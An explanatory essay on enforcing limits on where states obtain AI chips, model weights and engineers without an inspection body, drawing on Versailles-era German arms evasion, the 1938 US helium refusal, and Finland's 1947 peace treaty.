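# Restricting where states obtain AI chips, model weights and talent without an inspection body

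## What a sourcing restriction is, and who can enforce one

A sourcing restriction limits which suppliers a state may use to obtain goods, designs or people. States have accepted some of these restrictions by treaty, and victorious powers and the United Nations have imposed others. The 1947 peace treaty with Finland, for instance, barred the country from obtaining arms from Germany but let it buy them elsewhere within limits. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a rule could cover the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, the files that make up a finished system, and the engineers who build one.

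Such a rule needs an enforcer. Many arms control treaties assign checking to a verification body, which has the right to inspect, demand records and report on whether a state is complying. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification more broadly, as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. A rival state can do that too, with its own satellites and spies. A state that controls the supply can also refuse to hand anything over without first judging compliance. Whether either method works without inspectors depends on the kind of rule.

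A sourcing restriction binds the buying state, so a breach gives other states grounds for complaint against that state's government. An export control is a supplier state's own law that forbids sales abroad or requires a license for them. It binds the seller and needs no promise from the buyer. The US controls on AI chips that began in 2022 are export controls. A foreign company that obtains a forbidden chip may have helped someone break American law, but its government has broken no promise.

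A ceiling limits how much a state may possess, whoever supplied it, so enforcing one requires counting. Enforcing a sourcing restriction requires establishing where an item came from, even though a banned item may be identical to a lawful one. Arms control has faced a similar problem. Woolf (2011) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the US–Soviet SALT II treaty of 1979 set different limits for similar weapons, so it required each side to build them with differences that the other could observe from outside. Chips from different suppliers make no such visible difference to the outside of a data centre. Tags are an alternative, though someone has to enter the building to read them. UNIDIR explains that if every permitted item carries a unique tag, any untagged item is automatically a violation and inspectors need only check a sample.

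A sourcing restriction can also be meant mainly to prevent alliances rather than to limit quantities. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, notes that the settlements after the Second World War barred former Axis powers from cooperating with Germany and Japan on armaments, to make it harder for old partners to ally again. Tanner describes post-war controls in general as unilateral, coercive and often punitive, and argues that the coercion kept them from becoming lasting agreements.

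### Chips, weights and people

Of the three AI inputs, chips are the easiest to control. They supply most of the compute, or processing power, behind advanced AI, and they are physical objects that must travel from factory to buyer. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, compute is measurable, governments can withhold it, and it is detectable because large-scale AI development fills data centres. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufacturing roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts the many steps in the AI supply chain that have one to three manufacturers with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

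Larger training runs are also harder to hide. Belfield thinks that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) could be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and drawing 5 gigawatts. This estimate assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger concentrations of hardware, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case.

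The Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can also rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which lets them use chips they don't own. The text of a sourcing restriction has to specify whether a state "obtains" a chip when one of its companies rents time on it abroad, because otherwise the buyer will decide.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and the thief can make further copies before anyone responds. Timing therefore matters much more for weights than for chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a system for monitoring AI training "provides information, not a warning" if it catches a prohibited run only after somebody has copied the resulting model. Once weights have been copied,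 the enforcer's remaining option is to restrict hardware, since a copy is of little use to a state without the chips to run it.

An engineer who takes a job abroad can pass on knowledge to new colleagues. The move may leave records such as visas and announcements, but the engineer's conversations leave very little. Sending the engineer home after a year does not recover the knowledge already shared.

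No treaty in force appears to restrict where a state may obtain any of these inputs. The closest equivalent is a proposal, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic AI regulation. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it prohibits sales of certain sensitive chemicals to states that have not joined it (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Both designs include a verification body, so neither shows what would happen without one.

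### Three ways for one state to refuse

A unilateral veto is one state's power to stop a transfer alone. It comes in three forms.

The most familiar sourcing restriction is the supplier's licence. An exporter must ask its own government for permission to sell, and the government can refuse. The effect of a refusal depends on who else sells the product. The buyer loses a few weeks if dozens of firms in a dozen countries make it, but a refusal can be almost final when there are only two or three makers.

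A treaty can instead require a buyer to get a named state's consent before acquiring something. That state can refuse even if it doesn't make the product. Its power depends on the buyer's promise to ask, and a supplier outside the treaty is still free to sell to a buyer willing to break that promise.

The remaining form is a vote in a committee that decides by consensus. A single member's objection can block a transfer if the rule forbids transfers unless the committee makes an exception, but it keeps the trade going if the rule permits transfers until the members agree to forbid them. An objection can also protect a violator. UNIDIR notes that treaties may send a serious breach to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto the resolution that would punish it.

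All three forms work only on transfers that somebody submits for approval, which smugglers do not do. Diversion, the movement of goods from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one, often begins with a licence that a government granted in good faith. A veto can therefore reduce the cheating that an enforcer has to find, but somebody still has to look for the rest.

### From noticing a breach to undoing it

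An enforcer must notice a breach, attribute it to the right party, respond, and either undo the cheat's gain or offset it. If it fails at any of these steps, the cheat can end up better off.

States detect violations mostly through national technical means, their own ways of watching another state without its help. UNIDIR gives the official meaning as nationally owned technologies for monitoring another state's treaty obligations, and adds that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. These means include satellites, aircraft, ground-based sensors and intercepted communications. The United States and the Soviet Union openly relied on them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The article that Krepon quotes requires each party to use them "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." Woolf adds that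 the two states also agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring or conceal forces in ways that would impede it.

Even before on-site inspection, the superpowers cooperated by promising not to block each other's view. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means*, written as the US–Russian New START treaty neared its end, warned that the formal bans on interference would expire with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which each side exposes its launchers so that the other's satellites can count them. The method suits missiles better than chips. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show who supplied it. The supplier's name is on an invoice or on a component inside the building, so an enforcer needs intercepted messages, customs records or an informer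 to learn it.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), which presents a mathematical model built with cyberattacks in mind, distinguishes three ways attribution can fail. The defender may perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong party (misidentification). All three errors can also occur when enforcing a sourcing restriction. Suppose a rival finds forbidden chips in a laboratory. The government may have ordered them, a private firm may have bought them without the government's knowledge, or a broker in a third country may have lied to everyone about their destination, and each case calls for punishing a different party.

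Woolf says the next stage, deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation, is essentially political. Treaty language can be vague, data are incomplete, and leaders must judge how much the activity matters. If they find a breach, they can raise it privately, demand a correction, change their own forces to cancel the advantage, or leave the treaty. Without a verification body, the accuser does all of this itself, and other states may not believe it. Roberts gives two examples. The Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" allegations of Soviet chemical and biological warfare failed to persuade many allies, and critics continued to doubt that a pharmaceutical plant the United States bombed in Sudan was linked to weapons. He adds that governments that would rather not act on the evidence find it convenient to dispute it.

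A rival does have one advantage over a neutral body, which is a stronger motive to respond to cheating. Cheating that threatens one state may barely affect the other members of a treaty. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in restoring Iraq's. The state with the strongest motive to respond is therefore often the one whose evidence the others trust least.

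### When cheating pays

Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, put the central problem early. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, held that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Cheating does not pay if

p × q × S > G

where p is the chance that an enforcer detects the breach and attributes it correctly, q is the chance that the enforcer then responds, S is the cost that the response imposes, and G is the gain from cheating. The values that count are the ones in the would-be cheat's head. The inequality assumes that the cheat weighs averages and keeps G even when caught.

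The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the terms interact.

| p | q | S | p × q × S | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 | 8 | 10 | Cheating pays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 10 | Cheating does not pay |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 10 | Cheating pays |

Only the enforcer's resolve differs between the top two rows, and that change reverses the outcome. In the bottom row, the enforcer detects every violation but responds to only one in five, so the violator still gains by cheating. Critics of Cold War arms control had this case in mind. Woolf reports that many analysts expected the United States not to respond to Soviet violations even if it found them, because it lacked the military means or political will, and that some concluded closer monitoring could not save the treaties.

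Deterrence also depends on the kind of response. Roberts recounts that Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation from measures that go further and punish. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent because a cheat gains G if it gets away with it and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even." When a response both removes the gain and imposes the cost S, the condition becomes p × q × (S + G) > G. In the table's top row, that gives 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is exactly break-even, whereas punishment alone fell short. This combined response can work for illegally acquired chips, since a state can surrender them. Nobody can take back copied weights or taught skills with any confidence, so deterrence in those cases depends entirely on the penalty.

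A treaty can also survive without verification if G is close to zero. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification provisions, and US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the omission by arguing that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. That argument is hard to apply to a state that wants the best AI chips but isn't allowed to buy them.

### Why a compliant state cannot clear itself

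The calculation so far has covered states that cheat, but rival enforcement also harms states that comply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of states cheat, and that a warning sign, such as an unexplained shipment, appears for 80% of cheats and 20% of compliant states. Among 1,000 states, 80 of the 100 cheats and 180 of the 900 compliant states would show the sign. Of these 260 suspected states, 80 would be cheating, or about 31%.

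So more than two thirds of the suspects are innocent, even though the sign is four times as common among cheats. The figure depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. If half of all states cheated, the same sign would mean an 80% chance of guilt. A rival that already expects cheating will treat an ambiguous shipment as proof, while a friendly government looking at the same papers sees little cause for concern. Baliga and colleagues add that when one state becomes more aggressive, an observer blames it for more of what goes wrong, so other states can cheat at less risk.

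False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a rival wrongly blames a compliant state with probability f, complying no longer guarantees safety, so only the extra risk from cheating deters. The condition becomes (p − f) × q × S > G. In the middle row of the table, where cheating was not worthwhile, an f of 0.2 lowers the left side from 12 to 7.2 and makes cheating worthwhile. An enforcer that responds only when it is nearly certain avoids this problem, but its q is lower.

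Inspection helps distinguish compliant states from cheats because it produces evidence that the suspect does not control. If inspectors who catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant states visited all 260 suspects, they would pass 171 compliant states and 8 cheats. The chance that a state with a clean report is cheating would then be about 4%, down from 31% before inspection. Without inspectors, a compliant state can publish records or invite visitors it chooses, but a cheat can do the same after selecting the records and clearing the building of evidence. UNIDIR lists the ability to demonstrate compliance openly and continuously among the main purposes of verification, but warns that a violator may occasionally use the system to obtain a false finding of compliance.

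The parties to an agreement can inspect each other instead of relying on a neutral organisation. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) lists inspection by the parties separately from inspection by an implementing body, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other under their 1987 missile treaty. But a state may refuse inspection even if it is complying. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Daley suggests that a monitor checking how a country uses its AI chips could also learn how fast that country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities serve national security. A refusal to open the data centre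 is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the rival still has to decide what to do with its 31%.

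## 1919 to 1939: Germany's arms import ban before and after the inspectors left

In the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the victors of the First World War banned Germany from importing arms from anyone. Allied inspectors worked in Germany for about seven years and left in January 1927, while the ban stayed formally in force into the mid-1930s. Germany is therefore a test of one rule with and without inspection, but an imperfect one, because some of the most serious evasions took place in other countries, where the inspectors had no right to go.

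### What the treaty covered

Article 170 prohibited the import into Germany of "arms, munitions and war material of every kind". Article 171 added poison gas, tanks and armoured cars, which Germany could neither make nor import. Tanner points out that the treaty did not define war material, so Allied officers had to decide case by case whether something like a sporting rifle counted. The U.S. State Department's annotated text of these clauses, *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, mentions that Germany drew up its own list in a law of December 1920, which named 52 articles and banned the import of 31.

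The clause on people is Article 179, which the Harvard Law School Library's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) reproduces. Germany agreed to send no military missions abroad and to take appropriate measures to stop its nationals from joining foreign forces or giving military instruction in any foreign country. The Allies promised in return not to employ German instructors, although France could keep recruiting Germans for its Foreign Legion.

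Tanner summarises the treaty as prohibiting Germans from going abroad for military training, but Article 179 covers only those who serve or teach there, not those who go to learn. Other clauses might have covered students, since the treaty barred Germany from having a military air force, but an accuser would then have had to show that a student pilot abroad belonged to the German armed forces.

The submarine clause had a similar gap. Article 191, in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, says that building or acquiring any submarine "shall be forbidden in Germany". Article 190 barred Germany from acquiring warships beyond a few permitted replacements, so its navy could not lawfully have kept a submarine in a Dutch harbour. Neither article clearly covered a private company in the Netherlands that designed submarines for another country's navy.

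The larger weakness was that the treaty did not bind every supplier. The Allies could keep their own firms from selling to Germany, but the Netherlands and Soviet Russia had not signed the treaty.

### The control commission at work

The Allies set up separate control commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. Article 205 let inspectors go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished (reprinted with notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Tanner counts about 400 officers, 1,000 supporting staff and 33,381 control missions. German authorities had to destroy the surplus weapons themselves while the Allies watched, and Germany paid for the operation.

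The inspectors started without a reliable count of Germany's weapons. The treaty came into force late, after the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons with no Allied officer present. The two sides argued over how much Germany had destroyed before inspections began, and the Allies never established accurate figures for what remained.

German cooperation was poor from the start. Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns in one plant in Saxony, and in 1924 crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned the officers' cars. The commission began paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they exposed, capped at 10,000 marks. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, or about one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe. Still, the scheme shows that even inspectors with unlimited access depended on informers to tell them where to look.

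The Allies also disagreed about what the commission was for. France wanted to keep Germany weak and to punish breaches by occupying territory, while Britain suspected French ambitions and preferred diplomatic pressure. French officers held four of the nine votes on the military commission and British officers two, so France usually got its way. In 1923 the Allied ambassadors who oversaw the commission replaced majority voting with unanimity, which let British officers veto its activities, and its work slowed considerably.

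In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, which led Germany to meet most of their terms by that autumn. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in January 1923, but over unpaid reparations rather than disarmament. Germany responded with passive resistance, which stopped arms inspections for almost two years.

The commission nonetheless got Germany to destroy large numbers of weapons. By the spring of 1922, according to a *New York Times* count that Tanner cites, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. After the Ruhr crisis, the Allies carried out a general inspection, with more than 2,000 site visits over five months, and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. They considered the other 5% serious enough to keep troops in the Rhineland past a withdrawal deadline.

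Their main complaints at that point were that Germany had kept its General Staff, had not sufficiently disarmed its security police, was training irregular forces and had converted too little of its arms industry. All four concerned activity inside Germany. The military commission's three branches dealt with manpower, armaments and fortifications, and none specialised in imports or in what Germans did abroad. The commission's record is therefore good evidence that inspectors can enforce a ceiling on weapons, but it offers much less evidence on whether they can enforce a rule about where a state obtains them.

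### Schools in Russia and an office in The Hague

The Soviet army cooperated with the German army to gain technology and military expertise, and the German army wanted somewhere to test and train with forbidden weapons. Tanner dates the first arrangements to before the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored relations between the two countries in April 1922. Tanner lists tanks and artillery at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and military flying at Lipetsk. Aircraft production by the German company Junkers followed, but the schools took years to open.

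| Activity | Start | Allied inspectors in Germany at the start | End | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine design office, The Hague | 1922 | Naval commission at work | Still designing when Germany resumed building submarines in 1935 | Designs for Turkey, Finland and Spain |
| Flying school, Lipetsk | 1925 | Air commission gone since 1922; a guarantee committee remained | 1933 | About 120 fighter pilots |
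| Tank school, Kazan | Agreed 1926; courses from 1929 | Military commission about to leave; none by 1929 | 1933 | About 30 officers |

The work abroad began before the inspectors left, so their departure did not cause it. The design office opened while the naval commission, which lasted until September 1924, still had access to every German shipyard. Inspection at home may have encouraged the move, since an aircraft was easier to hide in Lipetsk than near Berlin. The commission helped make evasion slow and expensive and keep much of it small, but did not stop it.

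The graduates were few, but they could teach others. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of Germany's secretly trained soldiers, who even when fully mobilised would have been fewer than the French active army. Tanner considers the research, development and testing, at home and abroad, that kept German industry up to date to be more serious evasions. That knowledge also survived the closure of the schools, which shut in 1933 without any Allied action, when German-Soviet relations broke down after Hitler took power.

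The Dutch office went furthest in helping Germany develop weapons through work abroad. German shipyards had set it up under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with secret support from the German navy. It sold submarine designs to foreign navies, and the boats they built let German engineers test those designs at sea. One of these boats, the Finnish *Vesikko*, was the prototype for Germany's first new class of submarine. Tanner adds that German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. By the time Germany openly had submarines again, it already had a proven design and trained crews.

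### What the Allies knew

Tanner writes that secrecy kept the commission from getting hard evidence, partly because the German army did not tell its own government how far the cooperation went. One early sign came in July 1920, though, during the Soviet advance on Warsaw, when the commission asked Germany to stop a train carrying 100 cannon and 10,000 guns to Russia and the German government deliberately ignored the requests.

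In December 1926, German Social Democrats leaked to the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them into Germany. If the report was right, these imports clearly breached the ban, whatever the doubts about Article 179. The allegations were repeated in the German parliament, and the Soviets confirmed them. Before the leak, inspectors with unlimited access had failed for years to prove the case.

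The Allies did nothing about it. Within days of the leak they signed a protocol with Germany to withdraw the military commission on 31 January 1927. The U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* notes that more than a hundred questions about German compliance were open in June 1925 and that the parties had settled more than half by the time of the protocol. They left the disputes over fortifications and war material to diplomats.

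Politics explains the Allies' inaction better than a lack of proof does. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925, and the Allies wanted to protect that reconciliation. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, claimed that its withdrawal, despite known violations, was a concession made to secure Locarno. Tanner argues that the Allies had also come to see a German–Soviet alliance as a greater danger than the violations themselves. Punishing Germany for working with Moscow risked pushing the two closer together. In terms of the deterrence condition, the Allies were by then almost certain to detect a violation but very unlikely to respond to it.

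A right to inspect survived the commission. Article 213 obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations ordered by majority vote. The League prepared rules for teams of at least three experts of different nationalities, with wide powers of entry and search, but according to the U.S. State Department, Germany and the other defeated states never gave the assent the League asked for. The Council never used the right against Germany, which had joined the League in September 1926 and sat on the Council.

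The only case to come before the Council under these rules concerned Hungary, whose peace treaty contained a similar clause. On 1 January 1928, Austrian customs officers at the border station of Szent-Gotthard seized five railway cars of machine-gun parts from Italy that had been declared as "machine parts". Hungary's rivals Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia asked the League to intervene. The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and five months later it passed a resolution regretting how Hungary had handled the matter. Ordinary customs work had caught the shipment and the neighbours had strong reason to press the case, but nobody was penalised beyond losing the sale.

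By the time Germany openly abandoned the limits on its arms, the import ban was a small part of what had failed. On 16 March 1935, Germany reintroduced conscription, and the League Council condemned the move but did nothing more. On 18 June, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of its own, and a submarine force up to 45% the size of Britain's. Germany had launched its first new submarine, *U-1*, three days earlier, and it entered service on 29 June. When enforcement depends on rival states, any one of them can bargain a rule away. Britain had negotiated with Germany alone, and its consent made the naval clauses obsolete, even though they technically remained in force for the other parties.

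### Helium, 1938

In 1938 the United States used a much simpler method to deny Germany helium. Germany's passenger airships flew on hydrogen, which is flammable. The *Hindenburg* had caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people, and the Zeppelin company planned to fill its successor with helium. Practically all of the world's commercial helium came from natural gas fields in the United States.

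American law had long restricted helium exports. After the Hindenburg disaster, Congress passed the Helium Act of 1937, which allowed foreign sales in quantities of no military importance, but only if six members of the cabinet all recommended them. Five sat on the National Munitions Control Board, and the sixth was the Secretary of the Interior, Harold Ickes, whose department produced the gas. The other departments were willing to sell Germany nearly 18 million cubic feet, but after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Ickes refused his approval. President Franklin Roosevelt was inclined to allow the sale, but his Solicitor General advised that the law gave the president no power to overrule Ickes. The Zeppelin company's chairman, Hugo Eckener, travelled to Washington to plead for the gas but did not get it.

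Ickes could refuse to sell Germany helium without proving that it had broken a promise or knowing what was going on in its airship sheds. A sale with conditions would have been much harder to police. Germany was ready to promise that it would use the helium only for civilian flights, but somebody would have had to check once the gas had arrived. With a refusal, the United States had to watch only its own producers and exporters. The usual way round a refusal was to buy through a broker in a third country, but the United States had a near-monopoly on helium, so the broker would have needed an American licence too.

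The Allies never controlled the supply of tank training or submarine design as the United States controlled helium. Germany needed only one willing host for each, and found several. If the Soviet Union had had large helium fields, Eckener could have sought helium there. The American monopoly also depended on geology, which Germany could not change. A monopoly based on skill is less secure, because a buyer who is refused has a reason to learn the skill or hire people who already have it.

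A monopoly on one material does not prevent the buyer from using another. Refused helium, Germany filled its new airship, *Graf Zeppelin II*, with hydrogen and first flew it in September 1938. The airship never carried paying passengers, so the refusal did help to end the civilian service that Germany said it wanted the helium for. In the summer of 1939 the German air force used the airship to fly along the British coast and listen for radar signals.

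## 1947 to 1990: peace treaties that banned German arms, designs and technicians

The Allies' peace treaties of 1947 forbade Germany's partners in the Second World War to obtain arms from Germany, whereas the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 had forbidden Germany to import arms from anyone. Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany from 1941 to 1944, signed one of the 1947 treaties in Paris on 10 February. The treaty's ban on German suppliers lasted until September 1990, but after the first eighteen months no foreign official had a standing right even to ask Finland for information about it.

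The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and eight other states signed on the Allied side. The United States had never declared war on Finland and was not a party, and its absence became important in 1962.

### Goods, designs and people

Article 19 of the *Treaty of Peace with Finland* (UK Foreign Office, 1948) barred Finland from acquiring or manufacturing "any war material of German origin or design". Because the ban covered design as well as origin, a Finnish factory could not build a German gun from drawings, and the army could not buy a German-designed gun from a third country. The article also barred Finland from employing or training technicians "who are or have been nationals of Germany", so an engineer could not escape the ban by changing citizenship. The submarine *Vesikko* had given the Allies some reason to worry about German designs and people in Finland.

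Like the Versailles rule on military instructors, the clause on technicians did not cover people who went abroad to learn. Article 20 might have covered them where their training helped Germany rearm, because it obliged Finland to help the Allies prevent German rearmament outside German territory. Article 21 extended the ban to civil aircraft of German or Japanese design and those containing major assemblies from either country.

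Unlike the Versailles treaty, the 1947 treaty defined war material. An annex listed eight categories, from bayonets to the specialised tools of arms factories, and the Allies reserved the right to amend the list as science advanced. The annex covered only things specially designed or adapted for war, so a German lathe that could make either tractor parts or gun barrels was lawful.

Finland could also keep German weapons it already owned, because Article 19 required it to give up only those that exceeded the needs of its permitted forces. A Finnish depot could therefore lawfully hold a German gun from 1943 but not an identical one from 1950, and only paperwork would distinguish the two.

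Other articles applied regardless of supplier. Article 13 limited Finland to 41,900 men in its armed forces, 60 military aircraft and 10,000 tons of warships. Article 17 banned some weapons altogether, including atomic weapons, guided missiles, submarines and sea mines that explode without contact. These bans were also partly about Germany. The treaty with Hungary banned submarines too, although the country is landlocked, and Mihály Fülöp, in the volume Tanner edited, quotes two British service advisers on the reason. They wrote that Germans could have experimented on Lake Balaton, or had submarines built in sections in Hungary and sent to a port by rail.

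### Who was left to check

An Allied Control Commission had supervised the armistice in Finland since October 1944. Britain had only token representation on it, and its head was Andrei Zhdanov, the Communist Party leader in Leningrad. According to Finland 100's *Important dates*, the treaty came into force on 15 September 1947 and the commission left on 26 September. (Pauli Järvenpää, who wrote the Finnish chapter in Tanner's volume, gives 16 September for the treaty.)

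No inspection body replaced it. Article 34 made the Soviet and British heads of mission in Helsinki the Allies' joint representatives on how Finland carried out the treaty and what it meant. Finland had to give them the information and assistance they needed for at most eighteen months, until about March 1949. Article 35 also made the two diplomats the first judges of any dispute. This role had no such time limit, so a complaint could still be made after Finland no longer had to provide the information needed to support it. If the diplomats could not settle a dispute within two months, either party could take it to a commission of three, whose majority decision would be binding.

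The two heads of mission were supposed to act "in concert" but did not. Early in 1950 the British ambassador, Oswald Scott, reported to London that the Soviet legation had deliberately frustrated all his efforts to discuss the treaty, which left the Finns to interpret it as they liked.

Finland had one year to hand over or destroy any weapons its permitted forces did not need. In July 1948 its authorities reported a surplus of about 580,000 rifles, 61,000 machine guns, 3,000 artillery pieces and mortars, and 200 tanks, enough to equip fifteen divisions. Britain asked for the surplus that summer, partly to arm its own allies. The Soviet Union showed no interest, and Finland ignored Britain's request. In 1952 a Soviet military attaché told the Finnish commander-in-chief that Finland could do what it liked with the weapons.

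The limit on aircraft was not enforced either. A British air attaché counted 123 in January 1951, about twice the permitted 60. Finland replied that the limit applied only to front-line fighters, although the treaty says that the 60 include reserves. Britain never complained officially, and it sold Finland Vampire jets in 1953 and Gnat fighters in 1958. Both breaches were easy to detect, since Finland had supplied the weapons figures itself and anyone could count the aircraft, but both limits went unenforced because no second power minded.

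### The missile request of 1962

Finland's military leaders raised the question of missiles in August 1961, as tension over Berlin rose. They wanted surface-to-air missiles to defend Helsinki and perhaps some other cities. Article 17 was an obstacle, and the government was not yet ready to challenge it.

On 30 October the Soviet Union proposed military consultations under its 1948 friendship treaty with Finland, and for some weeks this overshadowed the question of missiles. The treaty committed Finland to resist an attack by Germany or its allies, alone or, if both sides agreed, with Soviet help. Kansikas (2017), in *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*, explains that the proposal was so alarming because many Finns thought Soviet troops who came to help might be the first step towards annexation. Finnish leaders spent the Cold War trying to avoid any need for consultations. Once the crisis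 had passed, the Soviet Union was willing to sell Finland MiG-21 fighters armed with air-to-air missiles.

Finland still needed a way around Article 17. Under Article 22, it could change the military clauses only by agreement with the Allied signatories or, as a member of the United Nations since 1955, with the Security Council. Going to the Security Council would have given a veto to the United States, which had not signed the treaty. Finland instead asked for a new interpretation of the existing text. Max Jakobson, a senior official at the Finnish foreign ministry, argued that the only missiles that existed in 1947 were offensive ones, such as the German V-1 and V-2, and that the ban did not cover defensive missiles invented since then.

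The argument was strained, since Article 17 forbids "any self-propelled or guided missiles". It could work only if Britain and the Soviet Union, in practice the only states with standing to contradict it, chose not to. Each therefore had a treaty-consent veto, but neither could physically stop the other from selling.

Finland put off buying the MiGs until it knew what the British government thought. The British worried more about the precedent than the missiles, because if "missiles" in the treaty could be reinterpreted to mean "offensive missiles", other words might be reinterpreted too.

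The United States objected in a note of 10 March 1962. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk* summarises Britain's reply of 16 April. To judge from the reply, Washington feared that Finnish air defences would end up serving the Soviet Union, which might gain control of Finland's early-warning radar. Britain accepted that Soviet control of the radar would be a disadvantage to NATO, but pointed out that the treaty prohibited neither radar nor fighters. It thought missiles would add comparatively little to that disadvantage, even in the worst case. Britain also expected Finland to buy some of the missiles from it, and hoped that the contacts between the two countries' armed forces would offset Finland's dealings with the Soviet military.

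Washington had also asked whether Finland would ignore a British refusal. London could not say for certain. It understood that the Finns intended to drop the request if Britain refused, but thought they might go ahead anyway if Moscow demanded consultations under the 1948 treaty and pressed Finland to merge its air defences with the Soviet system. London argued that a refusal would make that pressure harder to resist, because Finland would have no modern equipment of its own and would have lost confidence in the West.

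So the British government doubted that its veto would hold when it would most want to use it. Refusing at that point might also have left it without any influence over what came later. It therefore made sense to trade the veto for something while it still had value.

Britain consented in October 1962, provided that Finland bought roughly as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. Moscow then let the Finns know that it expected to supply all the surface-to-air missiles. Finland could not satisfy both, so it bought no surface-to-air missiles from either. Over the following year it took MiG-21s with air-to-air missiles from the Soviet Union and Vigilant anti-tank missiles from Britain. Finnish cities had no missile defence for another fifteen years because Britain and the Soviet Union each wanted the order, even though both had accepted Finland's reading of the treaty.

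Twenty years later Finland made the same argument about non-contact mines. Both powers agreed quickly, and in 1983 Finland bought mines from both.

### Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria

The great powers had agreed to use similar military clauses in the Finnish treaty and the three Balkan treaties, so Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria show what happened to much the same text in countries that had a different relationship with Moscow.

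Fülöp uses Hungary's military archives to show that it broke most of the treaty's military clauses under Soviet influence, as Hungary and the Soviet Union prepared for a war with Yugoslavia or the West. The treaty allowed Hungary 90 aircraft, including at most 70 combat aircraft, but in the autumn of 1948 it acquired 102 from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. Its army was limited to 65,000 men but reached 202,545 in 1952. It also acquired forbidden bombers and rocket launchers. Fülöp thinks Romania and Bulgaria most probably broke the clauses too, though he documents only the Hungarian case.

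The treaties provided for a council of the three main Allied envoys. Britain and the United States tried to turn it into a working control body, but the Soviet Union prevented this. The two Western governments held up the three defeated countries' admission to the United Nations until 1955 and then gave up protesting. They had no other means of pressure, and the Soviet Union, which could have enforced the treaties, was supplying the weapons.

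Fülöp's list of breaches covers quantities and types of weapon, and includes no forbidden purchase from Germany. Hungary may well have obeyed the German clause while breaking nearly all the clauses around it, because it got its arms from Moscow and had little need for a German supplier.

### Austria and the cost of asking

Austria regained its independence through the State Treaty of May 1955, which it signed with the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. The treaty did not limit the size of Austria's forces, but it copied the 1947 peace treaties' ban on "self-propelled or guided missiles". Robert Schuman told the French parliament that the arms limits were meant first to prevent cooperation between Austria and Germany, and only second to restrict weapons of mass destruction.

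At first the ban had no effect. Heinz Vetschera writes in Tanner's volume that none of the four powers reacted when Austria acquired a battalion of rocket launchers from Czechoslovakia in 1959, openly tested Swiss anti-tank missiles in the early 1960s, or drove a Swiss rocket launcher through Vienna in a 1965 parade.

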